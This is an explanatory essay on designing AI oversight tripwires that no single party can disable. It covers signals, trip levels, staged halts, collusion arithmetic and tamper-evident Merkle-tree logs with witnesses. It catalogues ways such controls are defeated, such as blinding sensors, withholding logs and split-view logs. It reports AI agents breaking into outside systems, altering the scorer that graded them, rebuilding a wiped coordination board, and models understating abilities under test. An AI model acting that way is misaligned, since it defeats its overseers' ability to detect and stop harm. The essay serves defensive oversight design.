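# Designing AI oversight tripwires that no single party can switch off

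## What an oversight tripwire is and how one can be switched off

An oversight tripwire is an arrangement in which a defined event in the development or use of an AI system triggers a defined consequence, without a fresh decision on whether to act. The event might be a model passing a test of its skill at breaking into computer networks, or a training run using more computing power than the company declared. The consequence might be a report to a public authority, an inspection, or a halt to training. Stock exchanges use a simple tripwire that stops trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains that people write this rule while they are calm so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

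In AI policy, "tripwire" has had a narrower meaning. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, used it for a dangerous capability that a model might acquire, such as the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The tripwire was the "if" half of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such commitments a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes extending them to models that a company uses only internally. Karnofsky discussed where to set tripwires and expressly left out enforcement, transparency and accountability. Those are also needed for a tripwire to work, so the word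 needs a wider sense, in which the tripwire is the whole arrangement and Karnofsky's capability is its trip level, meaning the measured value or event at which it goes off.

Most of the AI training pauses reported in 2026 don't meet the condition "without a fresh decision". In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then disclosed a pause of several weeks after incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay of at least six weeks to the training of its next model. No specific incident prompted the delay, according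 to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company acted "proactively".

These may all have been good decisions, but the same people could have decided the other way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". In a cautionary case from banking, Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

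### The five parts

A tripwire has a signal, a record, a decision rule, a consequence and a reset. One example is a monitoring rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

| Part | What it does | In OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Measures something about the system or its training | Software examines the model's tool use, its available reasoning and its full sequence of activity |
| Record | Keeps the measurements so that others can check them later | OpenAI's own logs |
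| Decision rule | Determines whether a measurement counts as a trip | A likely breach of a critical security boundary counts, unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Consequence | Follows from a trip | Staff "are expected to pause the activity" |
| Reset | Ends the consequence and returns to normal operation | OpenAI's own judgement |

The rule applies to evaluations with tools and to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the rule to all of Astra's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

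OpenAI's own wording relies on people to judge the alarm and stop the work, so the rule is only partly a tripwire, although Nolan describes the pause as automatic. The default is still important, because the work should stop whenever staff are unsure. On a smaller scale, Anthropic built a tool that goes further by blocking anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ending the task and alerting a human.

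All five parts are necessary. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while they happen, from oversight, which detects failures, repairs them or changes the incentives behind them. They argue that oversight meant to prevent failures needs a control to act through, and that no kind of oversight works if nobody can detect the failure. A monitor who can see a dangerous training run but has no way to get it stopped can only record it.

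### Who controls what

The developer is the company that trains or runs the frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable systems of its time. By default, the developer controls all five parts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI companies design their own voluntary commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria, and that no outside mechanism takes over when a company's internal governance fails.

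The monitor, which can be a person, an outside body or a piece of software, watches the signal continuously and has the power to raise the alarm or withhold it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review, but that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. The signal would then weaken even if no one tampered with it.

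An auditor is an outside body that periodically checks whether the developer and the monitor report truthfully. It controls whether anyone else has reason to believe the record, and its checks depend on access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

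The regulator is the public authority that sets the rules or enforces the consequence. Only the regulator can bind a developer that hasn't agreed to be bound, and only within its own jurisdiction. Chip makers and cloud providers supply the hardware that AI development depends on. A cloud provider can count the chips a customer is using and cut the customer off, while a chip maker decides what the hardware can report about the computations it runs.

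Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. As far as they could tell in October 2026, no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

### Six ways to switch it off

A pause that requires no fresh decision still depends on human judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. A party that wants to avoid a pause will try to influence those steps.

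A party can switch off a tripwire by blinding its sensor. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the scorer that graded them, so the measurement was wrong before any human looked at it. The AI system has no official role in the arrangement, but a designer has to assume that it may be able to reach the developer's tools.

A company can withhold or alter the record. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity. Missing logs hinder an auditor equally whether someone deleted them or failed to keep them. OpenAI also gave the outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, only six days on site and confined them to one part of the incident.

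Moving the trip level is harder to notice because every other part keeps working. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which has noted that it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after Astra neared the framework's critical threshold for hacking. The company describes its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That may well be right, but a company that can tighten its own trip level can also loosen it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that it can even write the list of triggers so that none of them ever binds.

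To block the decision, someone has to intervene after the alarm and before the trip. Under OpenAI's rule, for example, if a team wrongly declares a real alarm false in the twenty-ninth minute, the work continues even though the sensor and the log both functioned correctly.

A developer can also refuse, openly and well in advance, to carry out the consequence of a tripwire. An updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The mechanism can fail even when nobody refuses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch at OpenAI did not work when the company needed it.

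The last way to switch off a tripwire is to reset it too early, which undoes a trip that worked. During the 2026 incident, OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had been using and wiped the message board on which they were coordinating. Evaluations restarted, but the cause of the behaviour was still there, and within days the agents had built a new board.

Engineers will sometimes need to bypass the tripwire, meaning to disable it deliberately and temporarily, for instance during maintenance. They will also feel some pressure to do so because monitoring takes computing power. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring at about 20%. If nobody remembers to end the bypass, the tripwire stays off, just as if someone had sabotaged it.

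### Missed trips, false trips and tampering

A tripwire can fail in two ways. In a missed trip, the event happens but the consequence doesn't follow. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, so a signal was visible for about two months with no consequence attached to it. In a false trip, the consequence occurs without the event. False trips waste time and money, and people learn to ignore the alarm if they happen repeatedly; Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue among the ways in which human control fails. For a given signal, lowering the trip level usually reduces missed trips but increases false ones. OpenAI deliberately accepted that tradeoff with its 30-minute default. A party that wants to get rid of a tripwire might do best to set it off repeatedly until everyone else wants it bypassed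 too.

Designers also have to choose whether to make each part tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. A tamper-resistant part is built to make interference difficult, like a safe. A tamper-evident part is built so that interference leaves a trace others can detect, like the foil seal on a medicine bottle, which is easy to break but can't be put back. For equipment on the developer's own premises, tamper-evidence is usually the more realistic aim, because the developer has the time, staff and physical access to defeat most locks. But it only helps if someone outside the developer checks the seal and acts when it is broken. It also can't undo the interference. A tamper-evident log might have shown the investigators at OpenAI exactly which entries were missing, but it could not have restored them.

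### The single-party test

A designer can find many weaknesses by asking, for each party and each part, whether the tripwire would still work if that party refused, lied or disappeared. It still works if the consequence follows anyway or if the failure triggers a consequence of its own. Five parties (counting the chip maker or cloud provider as one), five parts and three kinds of failure make 75 cases, most of which are quick to settle.

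The three kinds of failure call for different remedies. If a developer openly refuses to pause, some other party needs the power to stop the training. Outsiders can't see a lie, so the design needs a second source for the same fact. If the monitor goes bankrupt or its connection drops, the tripwire still works only if silence from the monitor counts as a trip. OpenAI's 30-minute rule fails the test for the developer in all five parts. That is to be expected of an internal rule, which may still be a good one, but outsiders can rely on it only as far as they trust OpenAI.

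Passing shows that no single party can defeat the tripwire, but two parties acting together still might. Many safeguards that pass depend on a particular pair of parties, who can defeat them together. For example, if a pause ends only when both the developer and the monitor sign, the two can agree to lift it at any time. Similarly, if the design relies on the auditor to catch false evaluation results from the developer, the auditor can agree to confirm them, and even an honest monitor will then be relying on false results.

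The chances that a developer and its auditor will cheat are hardly independent when the developer pays the auditor or can offer it more work. If each had a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and the two chances were independent, both would cheat in one year out of 400. If the auditor instead went along with half of the developers who cheat, both would cheat in one year out of 40. This is collusion, a secret or tacit arrangement between overseers and the overseen to suppress or distort what they should report. Five parties make ten possible pairs, before counting larger groups, and checking them is a separate job that has to wait until the tripwire's parts are in place.

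### A running example

Larkfield is a fictional developer, and the numbers below are invented. It is training a new model on computers rented from a cloud provider, and it has signed an agreement with an outside monitor. Every day Larkfield sends the monitor a compute count, the running total of arithmetic operations used in training. Every two weeks it runs a fixed set of evaluations on the latest version of the model and sends the monitor the results.

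The agreement sets two trip levels. One is a compute count above the budget Larkfield declared before training. The other is a score of 50% or more on evaluations of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. When either figure crosses its level, the monitor notifies Larkfield and the regulator, and Larkfield's engineers must pause further training. Each quarter, an auditor paid by Larkfield compares the counts and results the monitor received with Larkfield's own logs. Training may resume after a "satisfactory review", but the agreement does not name the reviewer.

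## Choosing what the tripwire measures and when it trips

Larkfield's agreement uses two signals, a compute count and a score on hacking tests. A designer could also use reported incidents, lapses in safeguards, the share of AI research that AI does, or missed deadlines. Ideally, an outsider could measure the signal without the developer's help, the developer would find it hard to game, and the signal would reach its trip level while there was still time to act, but none of these six signals meets all three criteria.

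### Six candidate signals

| Signal | Who can measure it without the developer's help | How a developer could game it | How early it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A cloud provider, if the developer rents its chips | Split the run between providers, or get more out of each operation | Before training, if the developer must declare a budget |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Nobody before release; afterwards, anyone, but only with the safeguards on | Test half-heartedly, or train on the questions | During training, if the tests are frequent |
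| Reported incidents | Victims and security researchers, in part | Avoid looking, or define "incident" narrowly | After something has gone wrong |
| Lapses in safeguards | Almost nobody | Write standards too vague to breach | Usually before any harm |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Nobody | Pick a convenient measure of progress | Early in principle, late as some companies define it |
| Missed deadlines | Anyone, if the thing due is public | Set easy deadlines, extend them or file an empty report | Depends on the deadline |

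Compute is the earliest available measure, since a developer has to book chips before it can train anything, and the chips may one day be able to prove how much compute was used. But the danger depends on what training produces, and compute only measures the effort put in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A compute level fixed today will therefore let through more capable models as methods improve. OpenAI has since suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick for all laboratories, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity reflects the result of training, but measuring it requires access to the model, and the proposal doesn't set a trip level.

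Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the danger more directly, but they need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which outsiders can't get from the public product. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what others could get the model to do. Tests can also become less informative as models reach the top score or train on the test material. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data included some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

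The easiest way to game a capability test is to run it badly, because poor testing can make a dangerous model score as low as a safe one. This can also happen unintentionally. In the log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A model may also recognise a test and understate its harmful abilities. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for tests that still work in such cases.

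A tripwire based on incidents avoids arguments about what a test score means, and a victim can report an incident even if the developer won't. But it trips late, and a bill that sets the threshold in dollars of damage makes it trip even later. It also penalises whoever looks hardest for incidents. Axios reported that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Those break-ins could not have triggered a tripwire until someone looked for them.

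A lapse in safeguards, such as a monitoring system that is down or a test environment with an open route to the internet, is easier to establish than a dangerous ability. OpenAI used this signal in August 2026, when it paused only the internal activities with Astra that fell short of its stricter security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But someone has to be inside the company to find a lapse. In November, OpenAI announced that assessors from four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring on site (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This is a real improvement in access, although OpenAI chose to grant it.

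If AI does most of the work of improving AI, new dangers could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. The large developers watch for this, but they define it more by how fast AI improves than by how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the trip level at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. A later version clarifies that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. OpenAI's highest level is either a superhuman research agent or a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the developer will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it meets the second condition.

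*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive, that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, and that the company certifies the result itself. It proposes halting when AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be much easier to check, but it measures skill at tasks, so a developer might cross it without any speed-up in research, or research might speed up while the AI is still below it.

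Missed deadlines are the easiest signal to check. In its policy, Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can see whether one has appeared. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant extra risk. This second promise is weaker because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination. A company can also extend its own deadlines. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit and then extended the limit to six months, arguing that haste lowered the quality of the tests. That argument is plausible, but outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic disclosed it.

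Compute and capability tests fail for different reasons, so Larkfield is right to use both. Deadlines alone are a poor measure of danger, but they can ensure that the other readings keep coming in.

### When silence counts as a trip

A heartbeat is a regular message whose absence counts as a trip. Larkfield already sends the monitor a compute count every day, but under the present agreement nothing happens if the counts stop, so the simplest way for Larkfield to avoid a trip is to send nothing. With a heartbeat, the monitor's computer restarts a timer whenever a count arrives. If the timer runs out before the next count, the computer responds as if the count had crossed its trip level, and the consequence begins without anyone first having to find out why the message is missing.

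The heartbeat message must carry a current reading. Otherwise, Larkfield could leave a small program to report indefinitely that all is well. Even then, a heartbeat only protects against missing messages, since a false count can still arrive on time.

The drawback is false trips, since most missed messages have innocent causes. If one daily message in 200 goes astray, Larkfield will have almost two false trips a year. Waiting for two misses in a row would reduce that to about one in 110 years if the failures were independent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because an outage that blocks one message often blocks the next, but the grace period would still prevent many false trips. It would also give a dishonest developer one more day to train unobserved.

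A tripwire can also trip when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and announced more than three weeks later that the model had them. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2024, requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

Here, a false trip happens when a model is harmless but nobody can show that it is, and such trips may become common. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A small consequence like this is sensible when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

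### Why most trips are false

Suppose Larkfield's monitor makes 200 checks a year across several models, and that just one of the 200 involves a model that is truly dangerous. The test detects 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. It will then flag about four of the 199 safe cases (199 × 0.02 = 3.98), and on average 0.9 of the one dangerous case. The chance that any given trip is real is

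0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3.98) ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. People who hear that a test is "90% accurate" tend to expect a much higher figure. But there are 199 safe cases for every dangerous one, so even a low error rate among the safe cases produces most of the trips. A quiet check is much more informative, since only about one in 1,950 hides a dangerous model. These figures also depend on how common danger is. With ten dangerous cases in 200, the same test would be right about 70% of the times it tripped.

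Whether an 18% chance justifies a halt depends on the stakes. If a halt causes the same loss whether or not the alarm is real, and fully prevents the harm when it is, halting is justified once the harm would be more than about 5.4 times that loss. A possible pandemic easily meets that threshold, but a possible leak of some customer records may not. If false alarms forced Larkfield to stop everything four times a year, its engineers would also soon ask for a bypass.

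Staged consequences reduce the cost of false trips by starting small. Larkfield's agreement could use these stages:

| Stage | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Report | On any trip | The monitor notifies Larkfield and the regulator the same day |
| Inspect | Two days later, in every case | An outside team repeats the test with fresh questions |
| Slow | After a week, if the team has no result | Larkfield may use only half its declared computing power |
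| Halt | When the second test trips, or after two weeks without a result | Training stops |

The inspection does the most to separate real trips from false ones. If this second test has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent, a case that fails both has a 91% chance of being real. However, requiring a case to fail both tests catches only 81% of dangerous cases, down from 90% with the first test alone. Independent errors are also hard to achieve. If the same people run the same questions again, whatever misled them the first time will probably mislead them again, so the inspectors need questions of their own.

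A weakness of responding in stages is that someone can decide against each escalation. A staged response remains a tripwire only if each stage follows automatically unless the inspection clears the case in time. If the harm would be irreversible, training should stop first and the inspection should happen during the halt.

Existing company policies contain rough versions of this. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and during development as well for models at its "Critical" level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked" levels below its critical ones in April 2026. It also sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level.

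### Trip levels that their owner can move

The companies that wrote these policies can also change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development and twelve include rules for updating the policy.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy came close to a tripwire. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

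Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that a board member defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

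The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now think no laboratory's safety pledge is worth anything. These critics ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The collective action argument is a good reason not to rely on a single company's promise, but it doesn't count against a trip level that binds every developer. Anthropic itself writes that outside bodies governing all developers would probably be the best arrangement. The mast is an awkward comparison for the board member's case, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to it knowing that he would later want to get free, and a company in a commercial race can expect to want much the same.

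Version 3.0 keeps two conditional commitments to delay. One applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, and the other applies if every competitor at or near that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and the first commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists four more versions by July 8, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic publishes each new version with a record of the differences, so its trip levels are tamper-evident, but outsiders have no power to stop a change.

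OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that lowering the safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Changes to the framework itself go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints. The leadership then decides, and may do so without the group, but the board can reverse the decision.

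Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level, at which the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but had not done so. It paused part of the work and drew up stricter requirements, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 28 it restarted the large training run it had been holding back. Four days later it announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

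This arguably fits the framework's wording, and OpenAI accepted real delays. But OpenAI set the level, judged when Astra reached it, wrote the standard for continuing and decided it had met that standard. Even the US government relied on OpenAI for early notice, which the company gave voluntarily, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

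When a model at Google reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. That can be the right response to a false trip, but it also lets Google respond to an alarm by making it less sensitive. Google also considers the added risk of a release low if similar models from rivals are already available with few protections. For misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release, so a model that reaches a critical level can continue training without them. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, and unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" look over any changes.

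Companies need to revise their trip levels as tests improve and threats become clearer. The risk is that a company loosens a level while one of its models is approaching it. A designer can prevent this by fixing the level and the test version before a training run begins. A looser level would then apply only to later runs, while a stricter one could take effect at once.

### Numbers and judgement

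A tripwire can trip at a measured level or under a standard that someone has to apply, such as "imminent danger". The main advantage of a measured level is that everyone knows it in advance and an outsider with access can repeat the measurement. It also makes acting easier, since an engineer needs less courage to stop a run because the score reached 50% than to persuade management that the model is dangerous.

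However, numbers cover only what someone thought to measure. Anthropic gave this as a reason for abandoning prespecified tests in 2024, and added that such tests can also be too cautious. A person looking for danger in general can respond to things that no test was designed to find, such as the message board on which OpenAI's agents were coordinating. For future models, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, because its staff found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

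The main trouble with judgement is that whoever applies the standard controls the tripwire. Anthropic's chief executive said that November's six-week delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Nobody outside the company could check whether that condition held. A word like "imminent" also favours waiting, because conclusive proof that a danger is near may come only when it has arrived. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for red lines clear enough to put into practice.

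A designer can get most of the benefits of both a measured threshold and human judgement by letting people use their judgement to trip the wire but never to cancel a trip. Reaching the threshold then trips the wire without anyone's approval, and an inspector who notices something the tests missed can still trip it by hand. If no usable measurement exists, the next best option is to reverse the burden of proof, so that work stops unless the developer can show that it is safe to continue.

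Larkfield's agreement needs three changes besides the stages. It should keep the compute budget, the 50% level and the version of the hacking test unchanged until the run ends. It should count two missing daily messages in a row as a trip, and it should let the monitor call a trip on its own judgement. The monitor will still rely on counts and scores from Larkfield's own logs.

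## Keeping a record that no one can quietly change

Each quarter, Larkfield's auditor compares the figures the monitor received with Larkfield's own logs. If Larkfield had sent a false figure, an engineer could edit the logs to match before the auditor arrived, and the comparison would find nothing. A transparency log would expose the edit, because it is a shared record that people can add to but nobody can change or delete entries from without detection. Browser makers have relied on such logs for about a decade to catch false website certificates. The cryptography has held up well, but the people responsible for reading the logs haven't always read them.

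### Hashes and trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or all the weights of a model (the numbers that training adjusts). The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. If Larkfield publishes the hash of a test report today, it can't swap in a different report later, because the new report wouldn't match the published hash.

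Larkfield could publish a single hash of its whole log, but anyone who wanted to check one entry would then need a copy of all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log's operator hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. Suppose the log has four entries:

1. Monday: the trip level for the hacking test is 50%.
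2. Tuesday: the compute count is 31% of the declared budget.
3. Wednesday: the model scored 46% on the hacking test.
4. Thursday: engineers bypassed the tripwire for two hours.

```
              root = H(E, F)
             /              \
       E = H(A, B)      F = H(C, D)
        /      \          /      \
       A        B        C        D
       |        |        |        |
    entry 1  entry 2  entry 3  entry 4
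```

H is the hash function, A is the hash of entry 1, and E is the hash of A and B joined together. If someone changed the score in entry 3 to 41%, C, F and the root would all change. *RFC 9162*, a specification for certificate logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, has the operator put one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

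The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to everything in the log at that moment.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator sends the auditor two hashes, D and E. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get C, hashes C with D to get F, and hashes E with F. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. The auditor doesn't need copies of the other three entries.

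A consistency proof shows that today's log only adds to an earlier one. On Wednesday the log had three entries and its root was H(E, C), which the auditor kept. On Thursday the operator sends the hashes C, D and E. The auditor hashes E with C and checks that the result is Wednesday's root, so the first three entries must be unchanged. The auditor then hashes C with D to get F, and checks that hashing E with F gives Thursday's root. If Larkfield had altered entry 3 overnight, no set of hashes would pass both checks.

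These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. An inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and about 30 hashes for a log of a billion. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

### One log, two histories

All of this assumes that everyone sees the same log. The operator could keep two versions, showing the monitor one that includes Thursday's bypass and the regulator one that leaves it out, which is called a split view. Each version would have its own signed tree heads and valid proofs, so neither reader would notice anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that, without further protection, readers have to trust the log's operator.

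Readers can catch a cheating operator by comparing the tree heads it has signed. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots are proof the operator can't deny. But the readers have to find each other first, and by then they may already have acted on a false history.

Witnesses make the comparison before anyone relies on the log. A witness is an independent party that signs a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. Readers reject any head without enough of these signatures. A witness needs little storage because it has to keep only the latest head for each log, and Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a network of witnesses that do this for free. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, each signature also includes the time, so readers can detect when an operator is hiding recent entries by showing them a genuine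 but old head. Valsorda left the check for old heads out of the first version of the keyserver's monitoring tool and added it later.

If a log has *n* witnesses and readers require signatures from *k* of them, an operator maintaining a split view needs *k* signatures on each of the two histories, or 2*k* in all. An honest witness signs only one history, so *n* honest witnesses can supply at most *n* signatures. At least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must therefore collude by signing both. Requiring more signatures makes collusion harder, but it also makes the log easier to block, because *n* − *k* + 1 witnesses can stall it by refusing to sign.

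| Witnesses | Signatures required | Witnesses who must sign both histories | Refusals that stall the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

As the table shows, a log's operator can deceive readers even when fewer witnesses collude than the quorum (the number whose signatures readers require). Valsorda writes that readers are safe unless a quorum colludes with the log, but if readers require three signatures out of ten, the operator can send one history to three witnesses and another to three more, and all six can be honest. For that case, Valsorda proposes that the people who monitor the log require eight signatures, which raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed from none to one (3 + 8 − 10).

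If the AI developer runs the log, it shouldn't also run any of the witnesses. Valsorda's example, a directory of encryption keys, requires signatures from two of its three witnesses. His organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. One double-signing witness is enough to maintain a split view in a two-of-three system, so Geomys could in theory do so without colluding with anyone. That hardly matters for a demonstration, but it would make the witnesses useless in an AI tripwire.

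Witnesses that seem separate may also fail together. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians are running 15 purpose-built witness devices, but that the whole network depends on the reputation of TrustFabric, a team at Google. A flaw in the devices' shared software could affect all 15 at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

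### What certificate logs have caught

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file signed by an organisation called a certificate authority to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. The browser accepts certificates from any authority on its list, so one careless or hacked authority can put every website at risk.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them, for google.com, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, as Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues found in *Black Tulip* (2012). DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the damage, but the google.com certificate came to light only on August 28. DigiNotar generally stored its logs on servers the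 intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They therefore couldn't treat the absence of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened.

The breach prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. RFC 6962 first specified the system, and RFC 9162 revised it. An authority sends each certificate to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a fixed time. Anyone can check the logs for certificates that a website's owner never requested.

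Browsers give certificate authorities a reason to take part in logging. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* says Google Chrome rejects a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two different operators must have issued them. Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025) sets out the same numbers for Mozilla, and Apple's devices also refuse to connect if a certificate fails Apple's policy. Hardenize's *certificate transparency sct auditing* points out that an operator could issue a timestamp and never publish the certificate, but the two-operator rule makes collusion harder because an authority would need two operators to cheat with it, or one if it ran a log itself.

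A copy of Chrome stops enforcing its rule if it hasn't received a fresh list of approved logs for 70 days. The Chrome team explains that this lets new logs come into use on a predictable schedule. Without it, old browsers might reject good websites. For an AI tripwire, it is safer to keep checking when updates stop, because a developer could otherwise switch off the check by blocking them.

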